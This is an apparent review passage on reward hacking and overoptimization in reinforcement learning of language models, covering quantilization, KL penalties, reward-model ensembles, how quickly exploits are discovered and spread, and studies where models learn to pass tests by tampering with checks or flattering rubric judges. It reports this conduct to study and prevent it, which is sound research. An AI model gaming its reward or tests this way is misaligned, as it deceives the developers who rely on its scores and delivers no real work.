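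A quantilizer ranks possible actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, weighted by how likely each action is under a trusted base distribution. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. It follows that for any cost that is never negative,

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · expected cost under the base distribution

If q is 0.01 and the base distribution causes $1 of damage per action on average, the quantilizer causes at most $100 per action on average. The designer does not need to know what the damage is or which actions cause it. An exploit with a base probability of one in a million has a probability of at most one in 10,000 under the quantilizer, whether its score lead is 3 points or 3,000. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.3, raising the lead from 3 to 6 points raises the multiplier on the exploit's odds from 22,000 to 485 million.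 Best-of-n has a cap similar to the quantilizer's, because drawing n answers makes any particular answer at most n times as likely to appear.

The bound is useful only if exploits are rare in the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilization to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, which is very likely safe, but leaves open where a trusted distribution would come from. If the reference policy already cheats on one problem in a hundred, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may cheat every time. The cap also weakens if a system applies it separately at each step, because the factors multiply. With q = 0.01, each action could become 100 times as likely, and a particular sequence of three actions a million times as likely.

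Quantilization, like the chi-squared penalty, limits rare successes along with rare exploits. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that making a system optimize less strongly when it acts would significantly reduce performance, and does not expect the added protection to justify that loss.

### Training without a penalty

Many developers have removed the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, drops it for models that write out long chains of reasoning, on the grounds that these models have to move far from their starting point anyway. The recipe raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 30% to 50%, but the breakdown of that gain does not include removing the penalty. DAPO also replaced the reward model with an exact check and rewrote the problems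 so that every answer was a whole number. Such a check leaves few flaws to exploit, which makes the penalty easier to do without.

Other groups found that they needed at least a small penalty. Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, trained models to answer questions about distances and layouts in videos. Training easily collapsed without a KL penalty but was stable at β = 0.0001. A penalty that small cannot deter an exploit, because raising an output's frequency from one in a million to every answer would add only 0.0014 points of penalty, while correct formatting alone earned one point. The models exploited the formatting reward by leaving out the written observations that the prompt asked for. When the researchers added a reward for length, the models earned it in some answers by repeating empty formatting tags.

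The 2026 recipes described earlier use values of β from zero to 0.04, and newer experiments give mixed results on how much such penalties help. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) trained models using their own confidence as the reward, which tends to make answers short and uniform. A penalty of β = 0.005 moderately slowed this collapse. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested whether a penalty could stop an eight-billion-parameter model from exploiting a language-model judge. It compared the default of no penalty with values of β from 0.001 to 0.1, and evaluation with a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every setting. Ackermann and colleagues had found that a penalty rescued a smaller model trained against a judge, so the benefit seems to depend heavily on the judge and the task.

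Without a KL penalty, a pass/fail reward scores every way of passing equally. Dymetman points out that a policy that always gives the same passing answer gets the same reward as one that keeps the reference policy's full variety of passing answers. The same is true of a policy that passes only by cheating. Which of these policies a run produces depends on where it starts and how the algorithm updates the policy.

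PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and its relative GRPO limit how fast a policy can change by using clipping, which removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than about 20% before the model generates new answers. A token with a probability of 1% can therefore rise to about 1.2% in one round. At that rate, an exploit that depends on a single one-in-a-million token would need about 72 rounds to reach a probability of one half. If the exploit instead depends on five equally likely tokens with a combined probability of one in a million, all five can rise at once, and it would need about 15 rounds.

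Clipping slows an exploit without reducing its reward. Each round starts where the last one ended, so the changes still accumulate. DAPO also loosened the limit on increases in a token's probability from 20% to 28%, because the tighter limit was holding back rare tokens needed for exploration. The looser limit cuts the 72 rounds to about 54.

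## What overoptimization experiments show as pressure grows

Without a penalty, a policy can keep moving away from its starting point for as long as training lasts. Several groups have measured the true objective as the policy moves. It usually rises at first and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps climbing, and this fall is called overoptimization.

### The 2022 experiments

Using human judges would be expensive, because they would have to judge many answers at every level of optimization pressure. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with six billion parameters, which they called the gold model because its scores stood in for the true objective. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized a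 language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. On their scale, the unoptimized model averages zero and one unit is a standard deviation of the gold scores.

They applied pressure through best-of-n, with n up to 60,000, and through PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The formula given earlier for the divergence of best-of-n comes from a short calculation. Let u be the share of the original model's answers that score below a given answer. For a random answer, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, its density is n·u^(n−1), so

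KL = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · ln( n·u^(n−1) ) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula assumes that no two answers tie, but language models often give the same answer more than once. If a model already gives its highest-scoring answer half the time, best-of-n can at most double that answer's probability, a change of 0.69 nats. The formula gives 8.4 nats at n = 12,500. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) treats the formula as an upper bound and proposes closer estimates.

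### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues found that the true reward R follows simple curves when plotted against d = √KL:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods. A larger a makes the true reward rise faster, and a larger b makes it turn down sooner. The second formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right very near that point.

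The slope is zero at the peak, so a − 2b·d = 0 for best-of-n and a − b·ln d − b = 0 for reinforcement learning. The table gives the solutions, with illustrative coefficients chosen so that the two peaks have similar heights.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | a/(2b) | e^(a/b − 1) |
| True reward at the peak | a²/(4b) | b·e^(a/b − 1) |
| Example coefficients | a = 0.8, b = 0.2 | a = 0.3, b = 0.1 |
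| KL at the peak | 4 nats | 55 nats |
| True reward at the peak | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| KL at which the whole gain is gone | 16 nats | 403 nats |

In the best-of-n example, the gain peaks at about 147 answers and falls to zero at roughly 24 million.

The reinforcement learning peak is much more sensitive to the coefficients than the best-of-n peak. If a better reward model lowers the coefficient b by a fifth, the best-of-n peak moves from 4 to 6.25 nats, while the reinforcement learning peak moves from 55 to 245 nats. A small error in estimating b early in a reinforcement learning run can therefore put the predicted peak far from the real one.

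Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

Larger proxy reward models had smaller values of b, so they withstood more pressure. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as many distinct comparisons clearly helped, but training four times on the same ones made no difference.

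True reward does not necessarily peak at the point where an exploit breaks even. The break-even point depends on the exploit's proxy reward and cost, which both affect training, while the peak depends on the true reward, which training does not use. Past the peak, proxy reward keeps rising at every step, so a developer who watches only that score cannot tell that true reward is falling.

### The penalty as early stopping

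In one set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty. This did not change the true reward at a given divergence. A stronger penalty only made the run settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping earlier would have. But the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, so it widened the gap between the proxy and the true objective.

This fits the theory, since the optimal policy has the highest proxy reward available at its divergence, whether or not it gets that reward by exploiting flaws in the proxy. The result is also compatible with the rescue from collapse that Ackermann and colleagues reported, because a penalty helps a run that would otherwise go far past its peak, though stopping that run at the right moment might have helped as much. Gao and colleagues warned that their result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. PPO's own limit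 on the size of each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty did, and they did not know why.

### A larger policy did not overoptimize sooner

Gao and colleagues found that a larger language model exploited a reward model's flaws about as fast as a smaller one. They optimized models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same small proxy reward model. The larger model started with a higher true reward and gained less from optimization. But true reward peaked at almost the same divergence from the initial model in both cases, and the gap between proxy and true reward was nearly the same. A second comparison, with a much larger proxy, gave similar results.

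The formula for an exploit's share may explain this result. When the reward model and β are fixed, policy size affects the optimum only by changing how often the reference policy produces each answer. If the larger model wrote exploitable answers about as often as the smaller one, the two should overoptimize similarly. Gao and colleagues offer a similar explanation based on the Bayesian view, in which a larger model is simply a better prior. However, two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and neither model had much ability to search for flaws deliberately.

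### Why KL divergence is a poor common measure

In best-of-n sampling, KL divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of n. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, which used PPO without a KL penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. PPO also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the true reward and to lower it. The two methods looked much more alike when they plotted true reward against proxy reward, although PPO began with a larger gap between the two scores and reached a higher peak in true reward.

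Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculate how much reward a given divergence can buy. The optimal policy P\* satisfies r(y) = β ln(P\*(y)/Q(y)) + β ln Z, as shown earlier. Averaging this under P\* and under the reference policy Q, then subtracting, gives

reward gain = β · ( KL(P\*‖Q) + KL(Q‖P\*) )

They also show how to estimate this gain from the reference policy's answers alone, before any training. On a summarization task and a safety task, best-of-n came close to the limit at every divergence, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short, even after an extensive search for good settings. But best-of-n took a lot of computation, needing almost 10,000 answers per prompt at the high end.

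Much of the divergence in a reinforcement learning run therefore does not increase reward. For instance, a model might start preferring one synonym to another, which adds divergence without affecting either score. So a run at 50 nats has not necessarily put more pressure on the reward model than best-of-n sampling at 5 nats.

Even within one method, a larger divergence need not mean more exploitation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example with three equally likely answers, all worthless, where the proxy awards one point to the second. Raising the first answer to 70% and cutting the other two to 15% each produces a divergence of 0.28 nats and makes the exploited answer less likely. Raising the second answer from 33% to 40%, at the expense of the third, produces a divergence of only 0.013 nats but makes the exploited answer more likely.

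Measurement is another problem, because developers usually estimate a trained model's KL divergence from samples, and the estimates can be poor. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) plots true reward against logged KL values, some of which are negative, although KL divergence cannot be negative. The paper does not present these plots as a fitted scaling law.

### Methods without a separate reward model

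DPO and its relatives don't train a separate reward model that could be exploited. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained models of 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β. GPT-4 judged how often each model's summary beat one written by a person.

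With all three methods, performance rose and then fell in the same way. When penalties were weak, models often did best after a quarter of one pass through the training data and then got worse. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted the win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, the shape of their best-of-n curve. These results don't show which formula is better, so they are little help in predicting what happens far beyond the peak.

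The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. This differs from the 2022 result on policy size, but in DPO the language model is also its own reward model. Making it larger improves both the policy and the reward model, and Gao and colleagues had already found that larger reward models withstand more optimization pressure.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to preference data that don't fully determine which answers a model should give. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain only two comparisons, one favoring the first answer over the second and one favoring the reverse. The DPO loss requires only that these two answers stay equally likely, so a model that nearly always gives the third answer, which nobody judged, does as well as one that splits its answers between the first two. In a small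 artificial task, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data.

The usual training statistics did not predict this overoptimization. For DPO and SLiC, accuracy at predicting human preferences had little or no correlation with the win rate. Correcting for answer length, a known weakness of DPO, changed the curve but did not stop the overoptimization.

### What ensembles fix

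An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models, since an answer that one model overrates may not be overrated by the others. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the gold-model experiment with five proxies that differed only in random seed. They compared combining the scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the proxies. In some runs they also flipped a quarter of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement between people.

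With best-of-n, using the lowest score from several reward models, or their average minus a penalty for disagreement, caused no overoptimization up to n = 12,500. The plain average led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy, because one model's large error can still raise the average. With PPO, the first two methods reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty of β = 0.01. A single reward model needed β = 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, and its final performance dropped considerably.

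A KL penalty raises the lead an exploit needs to become common, while an ensemble reduces the lead it has. By the break-even formula, an exploit that starts at one in a million answers needs a lead of 2.8 points to make up half of them at the optimum when β = 0.2, but only 0.14 points when β = 0.01. The smaller penalty can therefore stop such an exploit only if the ensemble has already removed nearly all of its lead, or if training ends well before the optimum.

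In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. They trained the underlying language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, then trained five reward models from each of those language models. The 25 reward models of each size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But two that came from different language models disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

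That disagreement makes ensembles useful. Summaries chosen by best-of-n with a single large reward model won 85.3% of comparisons with the unoptimized model's summaries. With ensembles, the figure was 87.3% when the members shared an underlying model and 90% when they didn't. The judge for these comparisons was a larger reward model trained on the same human data, so it may have shared some of the ensembles' errors. In the reinforcement learning runs, evaluation with a separate judge not trained on that data showed more reward hacking.

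Reward model ensembles failed when all their members made the same mistake. About 8% of the answers in the assistant data contained lists. After reinforcement learning, roughly 50% did, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members. Summaries optimized for quality doubled in length, and those optimized for factual accuracy became shorter and omitted numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models trained on the same preferences can extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so their agreement far from the data isn't evidence that they are right.

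Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a version of this. If the members' errors are independent and average zero, optimizing the mean score of n members approaches the result of optimizing the true reward, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Averaging does not reduce any error that all members share. For example, if five members have independent errors of about 1 point each, the error of their mean is typically about 0.45 points. At β = 0.3, overrating an answer by 1 point multiplies its odds by 28, while overrating it by 0.45 points multiplies them by about 4. If all five members overrate the answer by 1 point, the factor is still 28.

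### How much pressure the data can support

The 2022 experiments showed that more preference data helped, but they yielded no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one for M comparisons and a divergence budget of K nats. They imagine a large collection of possible answers whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the answers relevant. For any policy that learns about the rewards only through the comparisons,

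true gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

The proof bounds the gain in two separate ways and takes the smaller bound:

- **The divergence budget.** A policy that starts with no information about the rewards and moves K nats can gain at most σ√(2K). This is the same limit as for exponential tilting of a normal distribution.
- **The data.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons reveal nothing about any other answer, so choosing one gains nothing on average. The best anyone can do is pick the highest of about 2pM normal draws, which is worth at most about σ√(2 ln(2pM)).

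Aouad and colleagues also show that, for large K and M, a policy can come within a factor of √2 of this bound. With 300,000 comparisons, the policy can compare every pair among 774 answers and so rank them all. It then draws about e^K of the relevant answers at random and returns the highest-ranked, much as best-of-n does. When the labels are noisy, it ranks answers by how often they win.

Extra data raises the ceiling very slowly. If every answer is relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

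The budget K should grow in proportion to ln(pM), because a smaller budget leaves some of the data's value unused and a larger one risks overoptimization. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats. For best-of-n, where K is close to ln n − 1, that means drawing ten times as many answers. Because p is unknown in practice, developers can use this rule to scale the budget but still have to find its starting level by experiment.

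The bound levels off as K grows but never falls. In the theoretical construction, the proxy is the best possible estimate of each answer's reward given the comparisons, and with such a proxy, a larger budget can't reduce the expected true reward. The decline in real experiments must therefore come from reward models that make worse use of their data, for instance by extrapolating confidently where they have no data.

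To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then measured the highest true reward that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. They also reweighted the same answers by exponential tilting, which approximates the optimum under a KL penalty.

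A straight line in √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained between 94.7% and 99.2% of the variation in peak reward across ten settings. For the smallest proxy with exact labels and best-of-n, it explained 99.2%, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. A line in ln M fit almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better than the square root when the labels were noisy. Support for the square root was statistically clear only for the two larger proxies. The data do establish that returns to more comparisons diminish very quickly.

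Every prompt in the experiments supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest a thousand. The results may therefore depend as much on the variety of prompts as on the number of comparisons. The researchers fitted the height of the peak but not its location, so the advice about K has only indirect support. They did not train a policy or use human preferences. The gold scores were not normally distributed on the four prompts they examined, but the formula still fitted well.

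### What an average can hide

All these curves show averages over many prompts, and individual prompts can behave quite differently. Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, the answer with the highest proxy score was a sponge, which has a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100, it was a description of a tornado, at −0.34. At n = 30,000, it was a definition of a pothole, at 0.55. The proxy score rose at each step, but the gold score fell and then recovered. The sponge is the right answer, yet the gold model scored the pothole higher. The gold model therefore has flaws of its own, which an experiment can't detect if it treats the gold scores as the truth.

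A smooth decline in the average can also hide a sudden switch to one exploit. Wahi works through a case with five possible answers. The worst exploit initially makes up 0.5% of answers and has the highest proxy score, but its true value is only 0.1. The table gives exact results for best-of-n.

| Answers drawn | Average true reward | Share of the worst exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 0.68 | 4% |
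| 100 | 0.29 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 99% |

With 100 draws, the average true reward is about where it started, but the system gives the worst exploit in two out of five answers. The exploit is already eight times as common as it was at the start when the average true reward peaks.

Under a KL penalty, the switch can be even sharper, because an exploit goes from rare to dominant within a narrow range of β. If exploits differ across prompts, the switches happen at different levels of pressure, so the average over all prompts may decline gradually even though each prompt changes abruptly.

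Rare but serious exploits may not show up in the average. Suppose optimization improves ordinary answers by half a unit, but turns one answer in a thousand into an exploit 20 units worse. The exploit lowers the average by about 0.02 units, so the average still rises by about 0.48. A developer who used the average to decide when to stop would keep optimizing.

The smooth trends may also fail for stronger models. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial Goodhart from their own models, but they suggested that it could abruptly break these trends. Measurements from weaker models would then give little warning.

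## The cost of finding an exploit

A KL penalty discourages a model from using an exploit, but the model has to find the exploit during training first, because reinforcement learning reinforces only what the model generates. Finding an exploit requires generating samples, which takes computing time.

### The chance of discovery

At each training step the model generates N answers, y₁ to y_N, and the algorithm moves the network's weights in the direction

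(1/N) Σ Aᵢ · ∇ ln P(yᵢ)

Aᵢ is the advantage of answer i, meaning its reward compared with the average, and ∇ ln P(yᵢ) is the change in the weights that makes that answer more likely. The sum includes only sampled answers, so an exploit outside the batch has no term in it. The exploit's probability may still change, because all answers share the same weights, but that change doesn't depend on how well the exploit would score.

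If the model produces the exploit with probability ε per answer, the chance that N independent answers include it at least once is

1 − (1 − ε)^N

Suppose ε is one in 10,000 and each step uses 256 prompts. With 16 answers (rollouts) per prompt, a step generates 4,096 answers, and the exploit appears in at least one of them about 34% of the time. With 64 rollouts per prompt, a step generates 16,384 answers, and the exploit appears about 81% of the time. The average wait is three steps with 16 rollouts and 1.2 with 64, a trivial difference in a run of several hundred steps. For rarer exploits, the number of rollouts can determine whether they appear during the run at all.

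| Exploit's probability per answer | One step, 16 rollouts | 100 steps, 16 rollouts | 1,000 steps, 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten thousand | 34% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| One in a million | 0.4% | 34% | over 99.9% |
| One in a hundred million | 0.004% | 0.4% | 15% |

Rarity protects far better here than under a KL penalty. If an exploit is a thousand times rarer, training needs about a thousand times as many samples to find it. With a penalty of β = 0.3, the same change adds only 2.1 points to the lead the exploit needs to take over.

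The formula treats ε as constant, but ε differs between prompts, and training on honest answers can raise or lower it before the exploit first appears.

### How one sample leads to the next

Once the exploit appears, its effect on training depends on the other answers to the same prompt, because GRPO scores each answer relative to its group. If one answer in a group of 16 passes by cheating and the other 15 fail, the exploit's advantage is about 3.75. If 12 of the others pass honestly, it is only about 0.47. If all 15 others pass, it is zero, and the update doesn't reinforce the exploit. So exploits spread mainly from problems that the model can't yet solve.

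A positive advantage makes the exploit more likely in the next batch, which then contains more copies to reinforce. The simplest model has one adjustable number, the log-odds of the exploit against everything else. While the exploit is rare, its log-odds rise at each step by an average amount proportional to its probability ε, so they rise ten times as fast for an exploit that is ten times as common. The first doubling of ε therefore takes about half of the time between the starting point and takeover, the second takes about a quarter, and all the later doublings together take the remaining quarter.

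Adding rollouts reinforces the exploit less than the discovery formula suggests. Going from 16 to 64 rollouts makes the exploit four times as likely to appear in a given group and about doubles its advantage when it does, but each answer then counts for a quarter as much in the average, so the net push toward the exploit doubles.

### Rare words as planted exploits

*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from the hosted model training company Prime Intellect, tested the effect of rarity directly. Researchers asked a one-billion-parameter Llama model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one particular word, without ever telling the model to use it. The table adds the chance that a batch of 128 answers from the original model would contain the word.

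| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Chance per batch | Steps until half of stories contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | over 99.9% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 87% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 45% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 33% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 18% | over 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% when the run ended at step 100. In related runs with a different word, that word stayed near zero for a long time, then rose to about half of answers within roughly 20 steps, much as the simple model predicts.

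Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is rare enough to be safe. That is true in principle, but every word in the test was fairly common compared with real exploits. All the starting shares are multiples of one in 640, so the figure for "Tuesday" probably comes from a single story. A behaviour that starts at one in a million would have had about a 1% chance of appearing even once in a run of 12,800 answers.

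The honest task also affected how quickly the model learned the exploit. In a second set of experiments, the model had to follow explicit writing instructions while a hidden bonus rewarded the word "silver". The word appeared in half of answers after 77 steps when the model could improve gradually on seven instructions, after 47 steps when the only instruction was one it already followed, and after 38 steps when the visible reward required following every instruction at once, which it almost never managed. In the last two cases, all answers get nearly the same visible reward, so most of the difference in their total reward comes from the hidden bonus.

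As a result, an obvious fix can fail. When the researchers added a rule against words containing the letter v, which rules out "silver", exploitation increased. The rule capped the honest score, leaving the bonus as the easiest way to gain reward. These are small effects in a small model, and Prime Intellect doesn't report how much they vary between repeated runs.

### Predicting when exploitation takes over

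*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied the timing on a larger scale, with 325 runs training Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems. In 305 of the runs, a flaw let the model influence the test of its own code. In the other 20, the check accepted code that merely reproduced the examples in the prompt. An exploit earned the same reward as a correct solution. Onset was the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers were exploits.

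The initial exploit rate did not determine when onset came. A model that exploited the flaw more often before training could take much longer to reach onset than one that rarely did. This is compatible with the forest stories, where rarer words generally took longer, because Prime Intellect changed only the word there and kept the model and prompt the same. Models with different initial exploit rates may also differ in how many problems they can solve honestly, and honest solutions compete with the exploit.

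Chance also affects the onset. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight training recipes ten times on the larger model. When they used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five, the average error was 23.5%.

Onset came at an earlier step with more rollouts per prompt. The standard recipe used 16 prompts per step with 16 rollouts each, or 256 answers. An exploit that occurs in one in 10,000 answers has a 2.5% chance of appearing in a step of that size, compared with 9.7% with 64 rollouts per prompt. But 64 rollouts per prompt also means generating four times as many answers per step, so onset may not come earlier in computing time.

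The order of the problems had a large effect. Starting with easy problems and moving on to harder ones, as training often does, led to earlier onset than many alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates hard problems late in training, when the model has already found an exploit and few honest solutions compete with it.

Their simulator, SimHack, predicts the onset of exploitation without running the full training. For each problem, it tracks only three probabilities: that the model answers correctly, exploits the flaw, or does something else. It draws simulated answers from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities with rules fitted to real runs, including how an exploit on one problem makes exploits on others more likely. Ten runs of the small model were enough to fit the simulator. Together they took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger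 model take.

The simulator's predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average across the eight recipes for the larger model. The error was exactly zero for the recipe with the lowest learning rate, probably because few of its runs reached onset and the researchers recorded the last step as the onset for runs that didn't. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9%, still about half the error from using five real runs.

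Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to choose four problem orders to delay exploitation. In real training, exploits took 96.6% longer on average to make up half the answers than with four ordinary orders. Accuracy without exploits, measured before that point, was 4.7% higher in relative terms. The ordinary orders included the easy-first order and one that put the most exploitable problems first, so the gain over a random order may be different. The flaw was still there, and the model could still learn to exploit it in a longer run.

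The runs used a KL penalty with β at 0.001 or 0.01, but the paper doesn't report the onset of exploitation separately for the two values. At either value, the penalty is far too small to offset the 3 points an exploit earns for passing the check.

Other changes to training can slow an exploit without altering its reward or penalty. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a known loophole and β at 0.001. Under ordinary training, the model was exploiting the loophole heavily after about 50 steps, and true reward fell to zero by the end of the second pass through the data. They also tried restricting each update to a few directions in weight space, taken from a short period of training on clean examples. Under the strictest version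 of this restriction, heavy exploitation did not develop within 400 steps, and true reward stayed near its peak.

### Flaws that accompany good answers

Models also start exploiting some flaws sooner than others, even when the flaws give the same reward. In rubric-based training, a language model judges each answer against written criteria. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known preferences in such a judge by adding half a point whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following and on health questions. They counted exploitation as having started once the bonus had noticeably raised the average score and the feature was common among top-scoring answers.

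In the six runs where the model exploited the preference, it started doing so between step 68 and step 478. Wang and colleagues explain the variation in timing with an odds ratio, measured over the first 60 steps. They divide the odds that a successful answer has the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful answer has it. A ratio above one means the feature is more common in successful answers.

| Task | Feature that earns the bonus | Odds ratio | Onset |
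|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Instruction following | A fixed format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |

Within each task, runs with a lower ratio had a later onset. A feature that often appears in good answers becomes more common as the model learns the task, which makes the exploit easier to find. A feature that appears mostly in bad answers becomes rarer unless the bonus outweighs the reward lost by giving a worse answer. Six runs is a small sample, but chance alone would put both sets of three in this order only one time in 36. Changing the bonus to 0.3 or 1 point did not remove the pattern.

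In two further runs, the model never exploited the preference, although the bonus was as large as in the other six. One run rewarded blessing phrases in instruction following, and the other rewarded the fixed format in answers to health questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the features were too rare in those settings for the model to find them in the time available.

An exploit can also spread slowly after a model finds it. Even after onset, the fixed format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of top-scoring answers, whatever the size of the bonus. When asked directly to produce each feature, Qwen3-4B managed the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. An exploit that is hard to carry out therefore takes longer to spread after discovery, and a more capable model would presumably have less difficulty with it.

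### What changes before exploitation becomes common

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) studied what a model learns during the long period when exploits are still rare. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on programming problems whose automatic tests had three known flaws. At regular intervals, they showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and why. Two other language models graded the replies.

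The model developed the abilities in sequence. Its judgements of whether a solution was correct passed the researchers' threshold at about step 27, and its predictions of what the tests would accept passed at about step 47. At about step 103, it began to describe ways of passing the tests without solving the problem. Sustained exploitation, defined as at least 25% of outputs exploiting the tests in two consecutive evaluations, began at about step 164. The share of outputs that solved the problem peaked at 49% near step 100 and later fell to 12%.

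This order doesn't mean the model had to reason about an exploit before first using one. In one of the paper's examples, the model already uses an exploit at step 40, but describes it in its reasoning as a proper solution. By step 140, on the same problem, it says in its reasoning that the code doesn't solve the problem but will pass the tests. The model may well have found the exploit by chance and only later learned to describe why it worked.

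The replies helped predict later exploit rates. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of outputs were exploits, those with high scores on the questions had an exploit rate of 37% twenty steps later, compared with 5% for those with low scores. A low exploit rate can therefore mean that the search for an exploit has not begun or is nearly over.

### A cost paid mostly once

Beigi and colleagues also tested whether a model that stops using an exploit has to find it again. At about step 180, when 40% of outputs were exploits, they switched a copy of the model to the true reward. Exploits fell to 6% of outputs within 20 steps and then to 3%. After 80 steps, they restored the flawed reward, and sustained exploitation returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

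The model's ability to describe the exploits had barely changed in the meantime. Beigi and colleagues see this as consistent with the exploits' quick return, but the remaining 3% may be enough to explain it. In Prime Intellect's much simpler experiment, a word went from appearing in 1.56% of stories to appearing in half of them in only 18 steps. Either way, training on the true reward did not make the exploits as hard to find as they were originally. It would have to make them about as rare as they were at the start, which gets harder as they disappear from the samples, because training can only penalize exploits that are sampled.

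Fixing some of the flaws did not make the model start over. In other copies, the researchers fixed two of the three flaws at step 180 without signaling the change to the model. Within 60 steps, 49% to 61% of outputs exploited the remaining flaw, depending on which one was left.

A model can also avoid searching for an exploit if another model has already found it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested models in an environment based on an arithmetic puzzle, where they could pass either by solving the puzzle or by altering the files that define and check it. Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone.

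The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. They had kept every solution that passed the flawed check, as developers commonly do, and about 1.2% of those, fewer than 200, were exploits. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. But once reinforcement learning began, most of the larger ones started to exploit the check within 100 steps, and two ended with exploit rates above 96%. Llama 3.1-8B never did, so a model doesn't always adopt an exploit it has been shown.

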